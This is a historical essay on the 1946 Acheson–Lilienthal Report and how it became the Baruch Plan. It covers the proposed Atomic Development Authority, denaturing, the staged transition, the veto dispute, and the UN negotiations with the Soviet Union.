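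The board therefore expected no large inspection system apart from the one for raw materials. If the ADA suspected something in a place it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court. If the evidence was good enough, the court would ask the government to let the ADA in. The board offered this as one possibility and admitted that it raised many questions. The most obvious is what would happen if the government refused. A refusal would also be a warning, though a much less clear one than an illegal mine.

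### Dangerous and safe activities

The consultants decided against having the Atomic Development Authority (ADA) run all atomic work, because they thought that people would find so large a monopoly hard to live under and that the irritation might cost the scheme its support. They also wanted independent scientists outside the ADA, partly to keep the organisation from becoming inbred. They therefore had to separate dangerous activities, which the ADA would run, from safe ones, which others could run. They counted an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three problems of making a bomb, or could do so after minor alterations. An activity was safe if, with a little supervision, the people running it could not use it to help make a bomb.

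| Activity | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Using radioactive tracers in medicine, science and industry | Safe | Provides no material for a weapon |
| Running small research reactors on denatured fuel | Safe | Too little fissile material, and of the wrong quality |
| Running large power reactors on denatured fuel | Safe with supervision | Turning the fuel into weapons would be slow and conspicuous |
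| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | Supplies the raw material |
| Enriching uranium | Dangerous | Produces uranium-235 |
| Running plutonium reactors and the plants that extract the plutonium | Dangerous | Produces plutonium |
| Research and development of atomic explosives | Dangerous | Turns the material into weapons |

The large power reactors were the difficult case. Each might produce between 100,000 and 1,000,000 kilowatts, and private companies and national governments would be keen to run them. To make bombs from the fuel of one such reactor, a government would have to shut the reactor down, remove the radioactive waste from the fuel, separate the fissile material from whatever the ADA had mixed into it, and set up a weapons plant. Barnard and colleagues guessed that this would take two or three years and yield a small number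 of bombs. They were therefore willing to call the reactors safe, as long as someone supervised their design, construction and operation.

The safe reactors would rely on the dangerous ones for their fuel. The consultants calculated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from the dangerous plants that had made its fuel. The ADA would therefore produce about half of the world's atomic power, and countries and companies could compete to produce the other half. They could not start for several years, because the ADA would first need to accumulate enough fuel.

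The consultants expected the line they had drawn between safe and dangerous activities to move. New discoveries could make a safe activity dangerous, and the ADA would then have to take over something a country had already built. They asked how it could do this but gave no answer. Deciding such cases would give the ADA considerable power over national industries, and the consultants left open which decisions would need the consent of governments.

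### Strategic balance and a seized plant

Any country with an ADA plant on its territory could send in soldiers and take it, and the consultants accepted that the ADA could not prevent this. The United Nations might provide guards, but these would be little more than a token against the host country's army. For protection, the consultants wanted the ADA to spread its mines, plants and stockpiles so that no major power could get far ahead of the others by seizing those within its borders. They called this a strategic balance and thought that the charter should probably contain a plan for it.

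If a government seized the ADA's facilities in its country after some years of operation, it might gain a uranium refinery, a large reactor, a plutonium extraction plant, and the stocks kept there, but it would not gain an arsenal. If the ADA had followed the consultants' advice, the stocks would be as small as economic operation allowed, and as much of the fissile material as practicable would be denatured or too dilute for a bomb. The government could run the reactor to make new plutonium or try to purify what it had seized, but either way it would still have to manufacture the weapons. In the chapter that Atomic Archive reproduces, the consultants estimated that it would need "a year or more" to make enough bombs to have an important influence on a war.

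Other governments would know about the seizure at once and would not have to argue about what it meant. Those with ADA plants on their territory could take them over and begin making bombs from a similar starting point. They could also prepare their defences or act together against the offender before it had an arsenal. The government that moved first would have only a short lead in the arms race it had started.

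The estimate of a year is for a militarily important number of bombs, so the first few might come sooner. The consultants gave no calculation for it. A government that planned the seizure in advance might also save time by secretly training a weapons team or building part of a purification plant. The balance protects only countries that have plants, so a small country without one would depend on a larger country to come to its aid.

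For the United States, the balance also meant building dangerous plants abroad. Barnard and colleagues openly acknowledged that as long as Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos were all in the United States, other countries had to trust American intentions or start secret programmes of their own. These countries could feel safer only when the Atomic Development Authority had built similar plants within their borders. Any major power that joined, including the Soviet Union, could expect to receive some of the equipment and experience that the United States was then trying to keep from it.

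The consultants valued a year's warning so highly because they feared surprise attack and believed that there was no adequate defence against atomic bombs. Nuclear Policy 101 finds the same fear in the Franck Report and in an earlier report by a group of project scientists under Zay Jeffries. Jeffries's group compared countries with atomic bombs to two men with machine guns in a room 100 feet square, where the attacker is sure to win. The lecture argues that this exaggerated the danger, because an attacker cannot be sure of winning if the victim can still strike back, and a government can protect some of its forces well enough to do so.

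This is a fair criticism of the assumption, though in 1946 only the United States had any bombs and nobody had built forces of that kind. It applies less to the strategic balance, which already contained a form of deterrence. A government would have little reason to seize a reactor if it expected its rivals to match whatever bombs it made. Later deterrence differed in relying on bombs that were ready to use rather than bombs that rivals could build within a year or so.

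### Denaturing and its limits

Denaturing fissile material means mixing it with another isotope of the same element, which makes it harder to use in a bomb but leaves it usable as reactor fuel. An ordinary chemical plant cannot separate the isotopes again. The consultants wrote that both uranium-235 and plutonium could be denatured, but they left out the details because these were still secret. The two materials turned out to be rather different in this respect.

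To denature uranium, the ADA would partly reverse its enrichment by mixing the uranium-235 with enough uranium-238 to make it useless for a bomb. Anyone who wanted the uranium-235 back would need an enrichment plant, although a smaller one than Oak Ridge. This is an obstacle only for a country that does not already have such a plant. When denatured uranium is used as fuel, some of the added uranium-238 also turns into plutonium, although the consultants thought that their safe power reactors would make no new fissile material as long as nobody put additional uranium or thorium into them.

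With plutonium, the unwanted isotopes build up in the reactor as it makes power. Nuclear Policy 101 explains that the most important of them, plutonium-240 and plutonium-242, give off neutrons and heat spontaneously. In a bomb as simple as the one dropped on Nagasaki, stray neutrons can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion. But a country may be able to use the plutonium without removing these isotopes by designing a bomb that tolerates them, so denaturing gives less protection with plutonium than with uranium.

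Barnard and colleagues had themselves warned that denatured material could be made usable by removing the denaturant, though this would take complex plants and considerable skill. They wrote that no method then known could use the material with the denaturant still in it. They doubted that anyone would find one, but admitted that such a development did "not appear to be in principle impossible". They gave this possibility as an example of why the ADA would need to keep reconsidering which activities were safe.

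Readers paid more attention to the claim than to the warnings. Time magazine called the passage on denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report and said the plan's effectiveness depended on it. Within two weeks of publication, Groves called together twelve scientists from the project to clear up the confusion. They included Oppenheimer and Thomas, who had signed the original report, as well as Hans Bethe, Arthur Compton and Glenn Seaborg, one of the discoverers of plutonium.

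The State Department released their statement on 9 April, and Atomic Archive reproduces it. The scientists wrote that denaturing alone could not make a system of control safe, and that the report had never claimed it could. A country without a separation plant would probably need one to three years to build one and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, while a country with a plant ready to run would need only some months. The scientists thought it unwise to count on even a year unless there was good reason to believe that no such plant existed. They added that denatured material could in some cases still make a much less effective weapon. They did not specify which material they meant, but the description fits plutonium better than uranium.

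According to Nuclear Policy 101, several of the scientists already knew in 1946 that better designs might overcome the problem with plutonium, and American tests in the late 1940s showed that such designs worked. If so, the public statement understated what they knew, presumably because of secrecy.

Only part of the plan depended on denaturing, although *Time* wrongly treated it as the basis of the whole. The ADA could own every mine, enrichment plant and plutonium reactor without it, and an illegal mine would be just as clear a warning. Whether denaturing worked mattered most for power reactors in national hands. If denatured plutonium could make a bomb, a reactor that used it as fuel would not be safe, and the ADA would have to run it or guard it closely. The ADA's share of the world's atomic power would then rise above one half, towards the complete monopoly that the consultants had rejected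 as unbearable. A country that seized ADA stocks of denatured plutonium might also need less time to make weapons from them.

### The stages

The consultants knew that no government would accept the ADA immediately and that the United States would not give up its advantages all at once. They expected a transition in two periods. Governments would first negotiate and ratify a charter, and the ADA would then take over its duties one by one, in an order the charter would probably set.

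On the order of the steps, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report insisted only that control of raw materials come first, because everything else the Atomic Development Authority did would depend on knowing where the uranium was and who had it. The report held that many schedules would work for the remaining steps. According to the text that Atomic Archive reproduces, their timing might decide whether countries accepted the plan but would not affect whether it could operate. The report therefore left the timing to the negotiators.

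Acheson's committee was a little more specific about information. In its covering letter it suggested at least four points at which the United States would have to disclose what it knew:

1. During the negotiations, the UNAEC and national legislatures would need enough information to judge whether the plan could work.
2. When governments established the ADA, it would need most of the remaining scientific knowledge.
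3. When the ADA was ready to run production plants, it would need the industrial know-how.
4. When the ADA took up research on explosives, in the last stage, it would need to know how to build a bomb.

The committee also estimated that the first disclosure might save as much as a year for a country that had the industry, scientists and ore to make a bomb within five years. It seriously doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could make one that quickly, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb less than three and a half years later.

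The consultants compared the information for the first stage with the list drawn up by Tolman's committee, which had sorted the project's secrets into those to release at once, those to release eventually, and those to keep unless there was effective international control. Much of what the UNAEC needed was already public or in the group for immediate release. The rest all came from the group for eventual release, and made up perhaps a third of that group. Tolman's committee had recommended releasing both groups even without an international agreement, because it thought long secrecy would slow American science. So the United States would be giving away early what its own advisers wanted to publish anyway. Byrnes had pointed out that the resolution creating the UNAEC did not oblige the United States to provide any information. The consultants replied that the commission could not begin its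 work without this information.

The committee expected the ADA to take over raw materials first, then production, and finally explosives. The consultants were careful to show that this order would protect the United States. One of their requirements was that a country "such as the United States" should still be relatively secure if a plan failed. During the transition the American plants would stay where they were and the disclosures would not move any bombs or uranium, so the United States would still be ahead if the arrangement broke down.

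That reassurance would not have appealed to the Soviet government, which later objected to the order of the stages. The ADA would begin by surveying and taking control of uranium, including any in the Soviet Union, while the United States still had the only bombs and plants for making them. Barnard and colleagues set no date or condition for ending this advantage.

Acheson's committee was careful to leave open when the United States would stop making bombs. The plan required it to stop "at some stage", but not necessarily when it made the proposal or when the ADA began work. The committee warned against reading the plan or the letter as favouring any particular time. The American government would decide in the light of its own security. This wording probably made it easier for Groves, who had told Truman a year earlier that the country was safer with its lead, to sign the same letter as Acheson.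 It also allowed a president to offer to stop production at the outset without contradicting the plan.

The consultants were even less definite about the bombs that already existed. They listed the stockpile among the American assets that negotiators would have to schedule very carefully, along with ore supplies, the Oak Ridge and Hanford plants, stocks of undenatured fissile material, and Los Alamos. They wrote that some of these activities would have to end, some of the assets would pass to the ADA, and some would need counterparts in other countries, but they did not say which of these applied to the bombs. No country would legally own atomic weapons once the plan was in full operation, but this left unclear whether the United States would dismantle its bombs or hand them over to the ADA.

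## How the report became the Baruch Plan, March to June 1946

Eleven weeks after the State Department published the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, Bernard Baruch presented a version of it to the UNAEC as American policy. He kept most of the technical scheme and added punishments that no country could veto.

### Relations with the Soviet Union in early 1946

Relations with Moscow worsened quickly while the consultants were writing. In mid-February the Canadian police detained a group of people suspected of spying for the Soviet Union. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected the previous September with documents that exposed them. The documents also exposed Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the Canadian side of the wartime atomic project and had given the Soviets information and small samples of uranium. British police arrested him on 4 March.

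On 22 February George Kennan, then the senior American diplomat in Moscow, sent Washington the cable now known as the Long Telegram. He argued that Soviet leaders did not believe in lasting coexistence with the United States but usually backed away when they met firm resistance. Anyone who accepted this would hesitate to sign a treaty that relied on Soviet goodwill.

Soviet troops stayed in Iran after 2 March, the deadline a wartime treaty had set for them to leave. Iran complained to the Security Council, which spent part of its first spring dealing with a permanent member's breach of an agreement. The troops left in May. On 5 March Churchill, by then out of office, spoke at Fulton, Missouri, with Truman on the platform. People remember the speech for the "iron curtain" across Europe, but Churchill also said that it would be wrong to entrust the secrets of the bomb to the United Nations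 while it was so young.

The consultants signed their report eleven days after the Fulton speech. Wu suggests that growing mistrust of the Soviet Union helped make Baruch so insistent on punishment. But this cannot fully explain the harder American line, because Senators Connally and Vandenberg had already demanded in December 1945 that safeguards come before any disclosure.

### Why Truman chose Baruch

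Truman named Baruch as the American representative on 18 March, two days after the consultants signed. According to Wu, the administration wanted him mainly for his political standing. Baruch had advised presidents of both parties, and the public trusted him. The administration hoped that Congress would allow it more freedom with him as negotiator.

The Senate had to confirm Baruch's appointment and would also have to approve any treaty. Before he had a plan, Baruch accepted the senators' main condition. He promised in writing that there would be no treaty or disclosures without safeguards, and no agreement of any kind without the consent of Congress. In return, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee pledged to have him confirmed without a hearing.

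Congress was also considering a bill on who should control atomic energy at home. Truman (1946) had written to Senator Brien McMahon in February that a new American commission should be able to carry out any international agreement at once. The main disputes were over the role of the armed forces and the release of information, and the Canadian spy case helped those who wanted strict secrecy. A negotiator who seemed willing to give away information could have endangered the bill, but few people would suspect Baruch of that.

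Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It put a civilian commission in charge of atomic energy, with a committee of officers to advise it on military matters. The federal government would own all fissile material in the country and license other atomic activities, much as the ADA would have done for the world. The Act also prohibited exchanging information with other countries about industrial uses until both houses of Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The ban applied even to Britain, to which Roosevelt had promised full collaboration after the war.

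The Act did not rule out international control, because a treaty would override any conflicting part of the Act. But Wu thinks its secrecy rules may have led other countries to doubt that the United States meant to give up its monopoly. Truman told reporters in June that the Senate's version "suited me exactly", according to the American Presidency Project.

### Baruch's team and the report's authors

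Baruch brought in friends from business. John Hancock and Ferdinand Eberstadt were bankers, Fred Searls was a mining engineer, and Herbert Swope was a former newspaper editor. Richard Tolman, the physicist who had drawn up the rules for releasing wartime research, became their scientific adviser.

The report's publication annoyed Baruch because people might take it for settled policy and see him as a "messenger boy". He was satisfied only after Truman and Byrnes assured him that his own views would count. He and Truman later gave different accounts of how much power this gave him.

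Baruch asked Acheson's committee and the consultants to remain available, but they declined to continue under him, partly because they wanted to be free to oppose him in public. Hancock had not wanted the consultants. He complained that scientists were "unbending" in their own field and carried the habit into politics.

The two groups still met from time to time. On 5 April Oppenheimer explained the report at Baruch's home. According to Hancock's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Oppenheimer thought the proposed system "entirely incompatible" with the Soviet system as it stood, but wanted the United States to make an honourable proposal and find out whether the Soviets were willing to cooperate.

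Oppenheimer also believed that Americans would act quickly if another country broke the agreement, but Hancock doubted it. He wrote that everyone had known Germany and Japan were rearming before the war, yet other countries had not prepared, and he did not think official confirmation would have made the United States fight. He expected that the United States would find it even harder to launch an atomic attack on a violator, and he called this "the crux of the issue". The objection was serious because the report's warning of a violation would be useful only if someone acted on it.

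Baruch at first wanted to propose disarmament of every kind. Byrnes told him it would be "a serious mistake" to add other weapons to his assignment, and a senator advised him to "stick to his knitting". Baruch then concentrated on making the atomic treaty as secure as he could, which to him meant punishing anyone who broke it.

The Acheson–Lilienthal group unanimously opposed Baruch's proposals to add penalties and remove the veto when the two groups met in May. Baruch's side objected that the report provided only a warning. Lilienthal agreed, but he and Acheson answered that no plan could provide absolute security. The State Department's *United States policy at the United Nations* lists the correspondence that followed. The consultants wrote to Baruch, Acheson to Byrnes, and Baruch to Truman, who replied with a memorandum on 7 June. Truman approved both proposals.

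Baruch had also written on 24 May to seven senior commanders, including Eisenhower and Truman's chief of staff, Admiral William Leahy, asking for their views on atomic control and on how to outlaw war itself. Eisenhower and Admiral Chester Nimitz doubted that penalties would work or that other countries would accept them, while General Carl Spaatz favoured them. Wu finds that their answers played no part in the decision.

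### What Baruch proposed on 14 June

Baruch opened by telling the UNAEC that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Much of the speech is in this style, but the proposals at the end are fairly specific and follow the report on most technical points. Baruch added that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing, as the project's scientists had warned in April.

| Subject | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan |
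|---|---|---|
| Mines | The ADA owns or leases all useful deposits and does the mining | The ADA has "dominion" over uranium and thorium, with the form of control depending on the deposit |
| The ADA's role | Owns and runs all dangerous plants | Manages or owns all dangerous activities, and always owns the fissile material |
| Opening survey of raw materials | Part of taking control of the deposits, which comes first | One of the ADA's earliest tasks; plans for production and distribution wait until everyone has the results |
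| Punishment | None proposed | Penalties written into the treaty, as immediate and certain as possible |
| Veto | Not discussed | No veto to protect a violator, in atomic matters only |
| Stages | Raw materials first; the rest left to negotiation | The charter fixes the stages or the means of moving between them |
| American bombs | Production stops "at some stage"; what happens to the stockpile is left open | Production stops and the bombs are disposed of once control is working and punishments are in place |

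Baruch's changes to ownership did little to reduce the ADA's control. His wording would let a company or government keep the title to a mine or plant, while the ADA ran it and controlled what it produced. That might have suited businessmen who disliked public ownership, but a Soviet official who did not want foreigners managing a Soviet plant would have gained little from keeping the title.

Under both versions the Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium deposits early. Baruch's version made this more obvious, since nobody could plan the distribution of ore until the survey was complete. The United States would explain enough during the negotiations for others to understand its proposals, but would disclose nothing more until countries had ratified the treaty.

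Baruch was more definite than the report about the bombs, because he said production would end once an "adequate" system was in effective operation. But he did not define "adequate" or set a date, and his team had not worked out the schedule. According to State Department minutes of a later meeting with military officers, Hancock asked for their views on stages because the delegation would probably have to present something within three or four weeks. At the same meeting, Baruch recalled that Connally and Vandenberg had been "most emphatic" about proceeding by stages.

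His main addition was a list of five offences for which the treaty should fix penalties:

1. possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
2. possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb illegally;
3. seizing a plant or other property that the ADA owned or licensed;
4. deliberately interfering with the ADA's work;
5. setting up or running a dangerous project without a licence, or against its terms.

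Baruch did not specify the penalties. He suggested that individuals might be held responsible, as at the trial of German leaders then under way at Nuremberg. But the Allies could try those leaders because they had already defeated and occupied Germany, whereas someone would have to arrest a Soviet or American minister before trying him.

Baruch offered the plan as a starting point for discussion, but it soon became a firm position. At a news conference on 20 June, a reporter asked Truman whether his endorsement covered the veto provisions. Truman answered that it covered "all the provisions which are in it" (Truman Library, 1946).

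### The dispute over punishment and the veto

The consultants deliberately left out punishment. Conant had told them at the start that it was a matter for the Security Council, and one of them thought it would be presumptuous for technical advisers to discuss it. They expected a serious violation to lead to war. Wu repeats an example one member of the group used during the drafting, in which the ruler of an imaginary country sends soldiers to seize an ADA factory and needs about a year to make a bomb. Meanwhile, the other members go to war with him using conventional weapons, and their aircraft attack the factory first.

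Baruch argued that countries had tried simply renouncing weapons before and that this had failed. He thought a country that gave up a "winning" weapon needed a better guarantee, and that it would not have one as long as a violator could veto its own punishment. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", he told the commission.

Baruch also argued that there would be no time for a long debate, because a country that seized an ADA plant might have a bomb in twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. The consultants had estimated that it would take a year or more to build enough bombs to matter in a war, and Baruch conceded that presumably no country would start a war with only one. The rest of the world might therefore have longer to respond than his speech implied.

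Baruch's proposal to remove the veto reversed an earlier American position. When governments were drafting the Charter, American experts had looked for a way to let the Council override a permanent member. They gave up because the administration would not let anyone send American troops into action without American consent. Baruch's exception to the veto would formally apply to the United States also. In practice the United States risked much less than the Soviet Union, because any penalty would still need a majority in the Council, where the United States had many friends and the Soviet Union could rely only on Poland.

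The American delegation defended the change on legal grounds in a memorandum on 12 July. It argued that the change would preserve the principle of great-power unanimity, because countries would accept the exception freely when they signed the treaty and it would cover only atomic energy. It also cited Article 51 of the Charter, which allows countries to defend themselves, alone or together, if an armed attack occurs. The treaty might define "armed attack" to include some of the steps that lead up to one.

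Acheson thought the whole argument missed the point. The fullest record of his view is the *Memorandum of Conversation* by John Ross, an adviser to the American delegation who spent three hours with him on 2 November 1946. Acheson called the talk of enforcement "paper talk". He said that no sanction was automatic, because the world had no sheriff who could enforce the law against a great power. If the Soviet Union, the country Americans were worried about, broke the treaty, he expected other countries to divide almost at once into a Soviet bloc and an American one, and the result would be war. The important question was whether governments would act, and the wording of a treaty could not settle it.

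The newspaper columnist Walter Lippmann also argued that a major violation would mean war whatever the voting rule. Even if the Security Council could vote to punish the Soviet Union without a Soviet veto, the countries in the majority would still have to fight the Soviet Union to carry out the decision. Whether they enforced it would therefore depend on their willingness to fight, not on the veto.

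This argument is strong, but the voting rule still had some value. A vote could have given countries legal authority to act against a secret bomb plant before any attack, when Article 51 might not apply. It could also have put pressure on hesitant allies. Acheson himself told Ross that the treaty obviously needed an enforcement system but that nobody should rely on it too heavily.

The treaty could have secured some of these benefits in another way, by releasing every member from its obligations as soon as the ADA reported a seizure. The consultants' strategic balance already worked much like this, without a vote in the Council. Baruch's method required the Soviet Union to give up its main protection in an organisation where it was heavily outnumbered. It also gave Soviet diplomats a respectable reason to reject the plan without discussing inspection or the ownership of mines. Bernhard Bechhoefer,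 a State Department official who worked on these negotiations, wrote that it let them oppose the plan "for the wrong reason" (quoted in Wu).

### Baruch's motives

Baruch probably meant what he said about punishment. He pressed for it although everyone who had written the report advised against it, and he held to it when Eisenhower and Nimitz expressed doubts. By November, according to Acheson, even Swope was "sick of it" and Baruch's staff were looking for a way out through Article 51. Baruch's letters asking generals how to outlaw war also suggest that he took that larger aim seriously, however unrealistic it was.

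Vanity could explain some of the same stubbornness. Baruch did not want to deliver another group's plan, and punishment was the part most clearly his own. Wu suggests that adding punishment may have made up for losing the chance to propose general disarmament, and quotes a historian who attributed the disarmament idea to both Baruch's idealism and his "expansive self-image". Vanity helps explain why Baruch wanted to change the report, but it does not show that he disbelieved in the change.

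Other writers emphasise American interests. Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, quotes Baruch as saying that America could get what it wanted if it insisted, since "we've got it and they haven't". Williams gives no date or source for the remark, so it is weak evidence for what Baruch thought in the spring. There is better evidence that the government as a whole wanted to keep the bomb until it felt safe. The Army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946, while the Soviet Union kept large forces, which made the bomb more important to American defence. In July Truman wrote to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm against it. But Baruch's critics on Acheson's committee had also wanted to protect the monopoly during the transition to international control.

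In the harshest account, the plan was propaganda, which the United States offered because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse. There is some evidence that Washington was in no hurry. Time reported in May that the government meant to "wait & see", and that officials saw the bomb as a restraint on Soviet power. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by mid-1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it once had of international control. Oppenheimer had also told Baruch's team in April that the plan was incompatible with the Soviet system.

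But Oppenheimer said this about his own proposal and still wanted to make the offer, so expecting a refusal does not show that Baruch wanted one. If he had mainly wanted to embarrass Moscow, the veto clause was also a poor choice, because it let Soviet diplomats present themselves as defenders of the Charter. The evidence better supports a less deliberate failing, that Baruch gave too little thought to what the Soviet Union could accept. Wu finds that Acheson's committee and the consultants had also said very little about what the Soviet Union would need to accept their plan. Baruch then made acceptance harder by adding a condition that mattered more to him than to the plan's chances of working.

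## The United Nations negotiations, June to December 1946

Baruch presented the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, where no member had a veto. The commission had twelve members in 1946, and under the rules described in its *Report to the Security Council* (1946), a majority could decide any question. The Soviet Union could block a proposal only when the commission's report reached the Security Council. The General Assembly had asked the commission to deal with all weapons of mass destruction, but the commission took up atomic energy first and spent the whole year on it.

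At the commission's second meeting, on 19 June, the delegates of Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, China and Mexico announced that their governments approved of the American plan. At the same meeting Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, presented a different proposal. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* that Soviet newspapers quoted most of Gromyko's speech two days later, although they had not yet told their readers what Baruch had proposed.

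### The Gromyko plan

Gromyko introduced two resolutions, which Wu summarises. One called for an agreement banning the production and use of atomic weapons. Countries with bombs would destroy them within three months, and every party would pass laws to punish violators. The other resolution would set up two committees, one to recommend how countries should exchange scientific information and one to look for ways to enforce the ban, including sanctions. Supervision would therefore come after the ban, and only if governments could agree on it.

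National laws might deter a private company from dealing in uranium, but they would do little to stop a government from making bombs, because the same government would control the prosecutors. The only other means of enforcement was sanctions by the Security Council, where Gromyko insisted on keeping the veto. His only direct answer to Baruch on 19 June was that members should resist any attempt to weaken the unanimity rule.

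Wu quotes a historian who thought Gromyko had offered "no plan at all", only a few principles and a proposal for committees. This is a fair description of Gromyko's proposals on supervision, but his deadline for destroying the bombs was more precise than anything the United States had said about them.

Gromyko's first step would have required the United States to give up its bombs in return for a promise. The Soviet Union had no bombs to destroy, and nobody would have been able to check whether it was building any. Soviet delegates conceded that a second agreement, on control, could not be guaranteed. In October Baruch said at Freedom House, a civic organisation in New York, that the United States would destroy its bombs if the world joined a pact against atomic war. But he asked why America alone should "make sacrifices by way of unilateral disarmament".

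The Soviet government had a similar complaint about the first step in the American plan, which would require it to let foreigners survey its uranium while the United States kept its bombs. Soviet delegates asked what assurance they had that the Americans would ever destroy the bombs. The Americans kept to Baruch's position of 14 June that they would do so once effective safeguards were working.

### The July talks and the Bikini tests

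Some American officials wanted to postpone discussion of the veto. At the end of June, James E. Doyle, an assistant in the State Department, advised Acheson to limit the talks to what an international authority would do, and thought it unwise to take up enforcement so early (*Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle*, 1946). Baruch did not follow this advice. On 12 July, his delegation submitted its legal defence of removing the veto.

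By then a small group of delegates under an Australian chairman had met five times without taking any votes. The chairman reported that they disagreed about whether to negotiate a ban by itself or only as part of a general plan, what kind of international controls to have, and how these controls should relate to the United Nations. The commission then referred the dispute to Committee 2, which included all twelve commission members.

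On 24 July, at that committee's second meeting, Gromyko said the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". The UN Atomic Energy Commission lists a meeting of Committee 2 on that date, and Wu also places the speech there, but Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) places it in a closed meeting of the Security Council.

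In a July speech to the committee, Gromyko also attacked inspection. He said that it was irreconcilable with state sovereignty, that other delegates greatly exaggerated its importance, and that the only real method of control was cooperation among members of the United Nations. This objection went beyond the order of the stages, since any violation of sovereignty would be just as great after the United States had destroyed its bombs. It also left unclear what Gromyko's own committee on compliance could recommend. Baruch replied in October that every treaty reduces a country's sovereignty somewhat and that countries accept this freely because they gain by it.

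During the same weeks, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, exploding one above a fleet of empty ships on 1 July and the other underwater on 25 July. The second bomb exploded while it was still 24 July in New York, the day Gromyko rejected the American plan.

The Bikini tests of July 1946 made the American offer look less sincere, because the United States was proposing to give up its bombs while using two of them to learn what they did to warships. The timing was a coincidence, since American officers had been planning the tests for months. The tests also cannot explain the Soviet position, which Gromyko had set out on 19 June, before the first test.

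### The problem of stages

The American and Soviet plans both would have ended with no country having atomic bombs and with some kind of international supervision. They differed greatly in what each side would have if the process broke down halfway, and governments that expected each other to cheat cared more about that than about the final arrangement.

The table below follows the American plan and lists disclosures in the order Acheson's committee had suggested in March. The bombs come last because Baruch had made their disposal depend on working controls.

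| Step in the American plan | The United States gives up | The Soviet Union gives up | What each side has if the process stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Governments negotiate the treaty | Enough theory to explain its proposals | Nothing | The United States has its bombs, its plants and nearly all its know-how. The Soviet Union has its secret programme and slightly more knowledge. |
| 2. The treaty takes effect, and the ADA surveys and takes control of uranium | Most of its remaining scientific information, and control of its ore | The secrecy of its ore deposits, and control of the ore it needs for a bomb | The United States has its bombs and plants, and knows where Soviet uranium is. The Soviet Union can take back its ore, but it has lost time and secrecy. |
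| 3. The ADA takes over existing plants and builds new ones in other countries | Industrial know-how, and control of Oak Ridge and Hanford | Control of any plants it has, and the right to keep foreign staff out | The United States has its bombs and can seize the plants on its territory. The Soviet Union has the know-how and can seize any ADA plant on its own. |
| 4. The United States disposes of its bombs | Its bombs, and its knowledge of how to make them | Nothing more | Neither side has bombs. Each can seize ADA plants, but the United States has more people with experience of making bombs. |

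Under the Gromyko plan, the bombs would go near the beginning:

| Step in the Soviet plan | The United States gives up | The Soviet Union gives up | What each side has if the process stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Governments agree to a ban | A promise not to make or use bombs | The same promise | The United States has its bombs and plants. The Soviet Union has its secret programme. |
| 2. Countries destroy their bombs within three months | Its bombs | Nothing, because it has no bombs | The United States has its plants and know-how. The Soviet Union has a programme that no inspector may visit. |
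| 3. Countries pass laws against violations | A promise to prosecute its own violators | The same promise | Nothing has changed since step 2. Each government polices itself. |
| 4. Countries exchange information and try to agree on supervision | Scientific information | Scientific information, and whatever access it agrees to | The Soviet Union has gained knowledge. If the talks on supervision fail, there are still no inspectors. |

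The Soviet Union would have been worst off if the American plan had stopped after step 2. By then it would have interrupted its own work and shown foreigners where its uranium was, while the United States still had the only bombs and might still be making more. The Soviet government could expel the surveyors, but they would still know what they had seen. A survey of remote regions might also help the United States choose bombing targets.

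For the United States, the worst place to stop was after step 2 of the Soviet plan. Its loss would be easier to reverse, because the plants that had produced the first bombs could produce more. But it would have to break a treaty openly to rebuild its stock, while the Soviet Union could go on breaking the treaty in secret. Bush had also argued to the consultants in the spring that if the United States gave up its monopoly in one step, the Soviet Union's large army would make it the stronger power.

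A compromise would have had to mix the two orders. For example, the United States might have stopped making bombs on the day the uranium survey began and locked up its stock under joint guard as the survey advanced. Stimson's proposal of September 1945 had contained similar steps. The Soviet Union would then have lost less if the process had stopped after the survey. The United States would still have had some advantage, because its engineers knew how to make bombs and Soviet engineers did not.

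The American delegation did not offer a schedule of this kind in 1946. Its memorandum of 2 July stated that the treaty should specify when national possession of atomic weapons would become illegal, but suggested no date or condition. In December the UN Atomic Energy Commission listed the transition to international control among the questions it still had to study. The United States and the Soviet Union spent six months arguing over which of them should go first, but did not negotiate over a timetable.

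### Wallace's letter and Baruch's reply

The best-known criticism of the order of stages in the American plan came from Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce. On 23 July he wrote Truman a long letter about relations with the Soviet Union. He asked how American actions since the war looked to other countries, citing the Bikini tests, the continued production of bombs, and the air bases from which the United States could attack half the globe. He then asked how Americans would feel if Russia had the bomb and they did not.

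Wallace compared the atomic negotiations to a card game. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards: the Americans did not know how far its atomic research had got, or how much uranium and thorium it had. The United States held much better cards, including bombs, working plants and long-range bombers. Yet it was asking the Soviet Union to show both its cards at once, and would decide afterwards whether to continue the game. Wallace wanted a treaty that fixed the sequence of events in advance. According to a newspaper report of the time, Papers Past's *Wallace Again*, he thought the United States should seek an agreement even though the Soviet Union might prefer to stall until it had caught up.

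The letter had little effect on Truman. In an account published by the Truman Library, he described it as a political document that "covered everything from Genesis to Revelations" and suspected Wallace of writing it for the record. The Commerce Department published the letter in September, when it seemed likely to leak. Truman demanded Wallace's resignation on 20 September.

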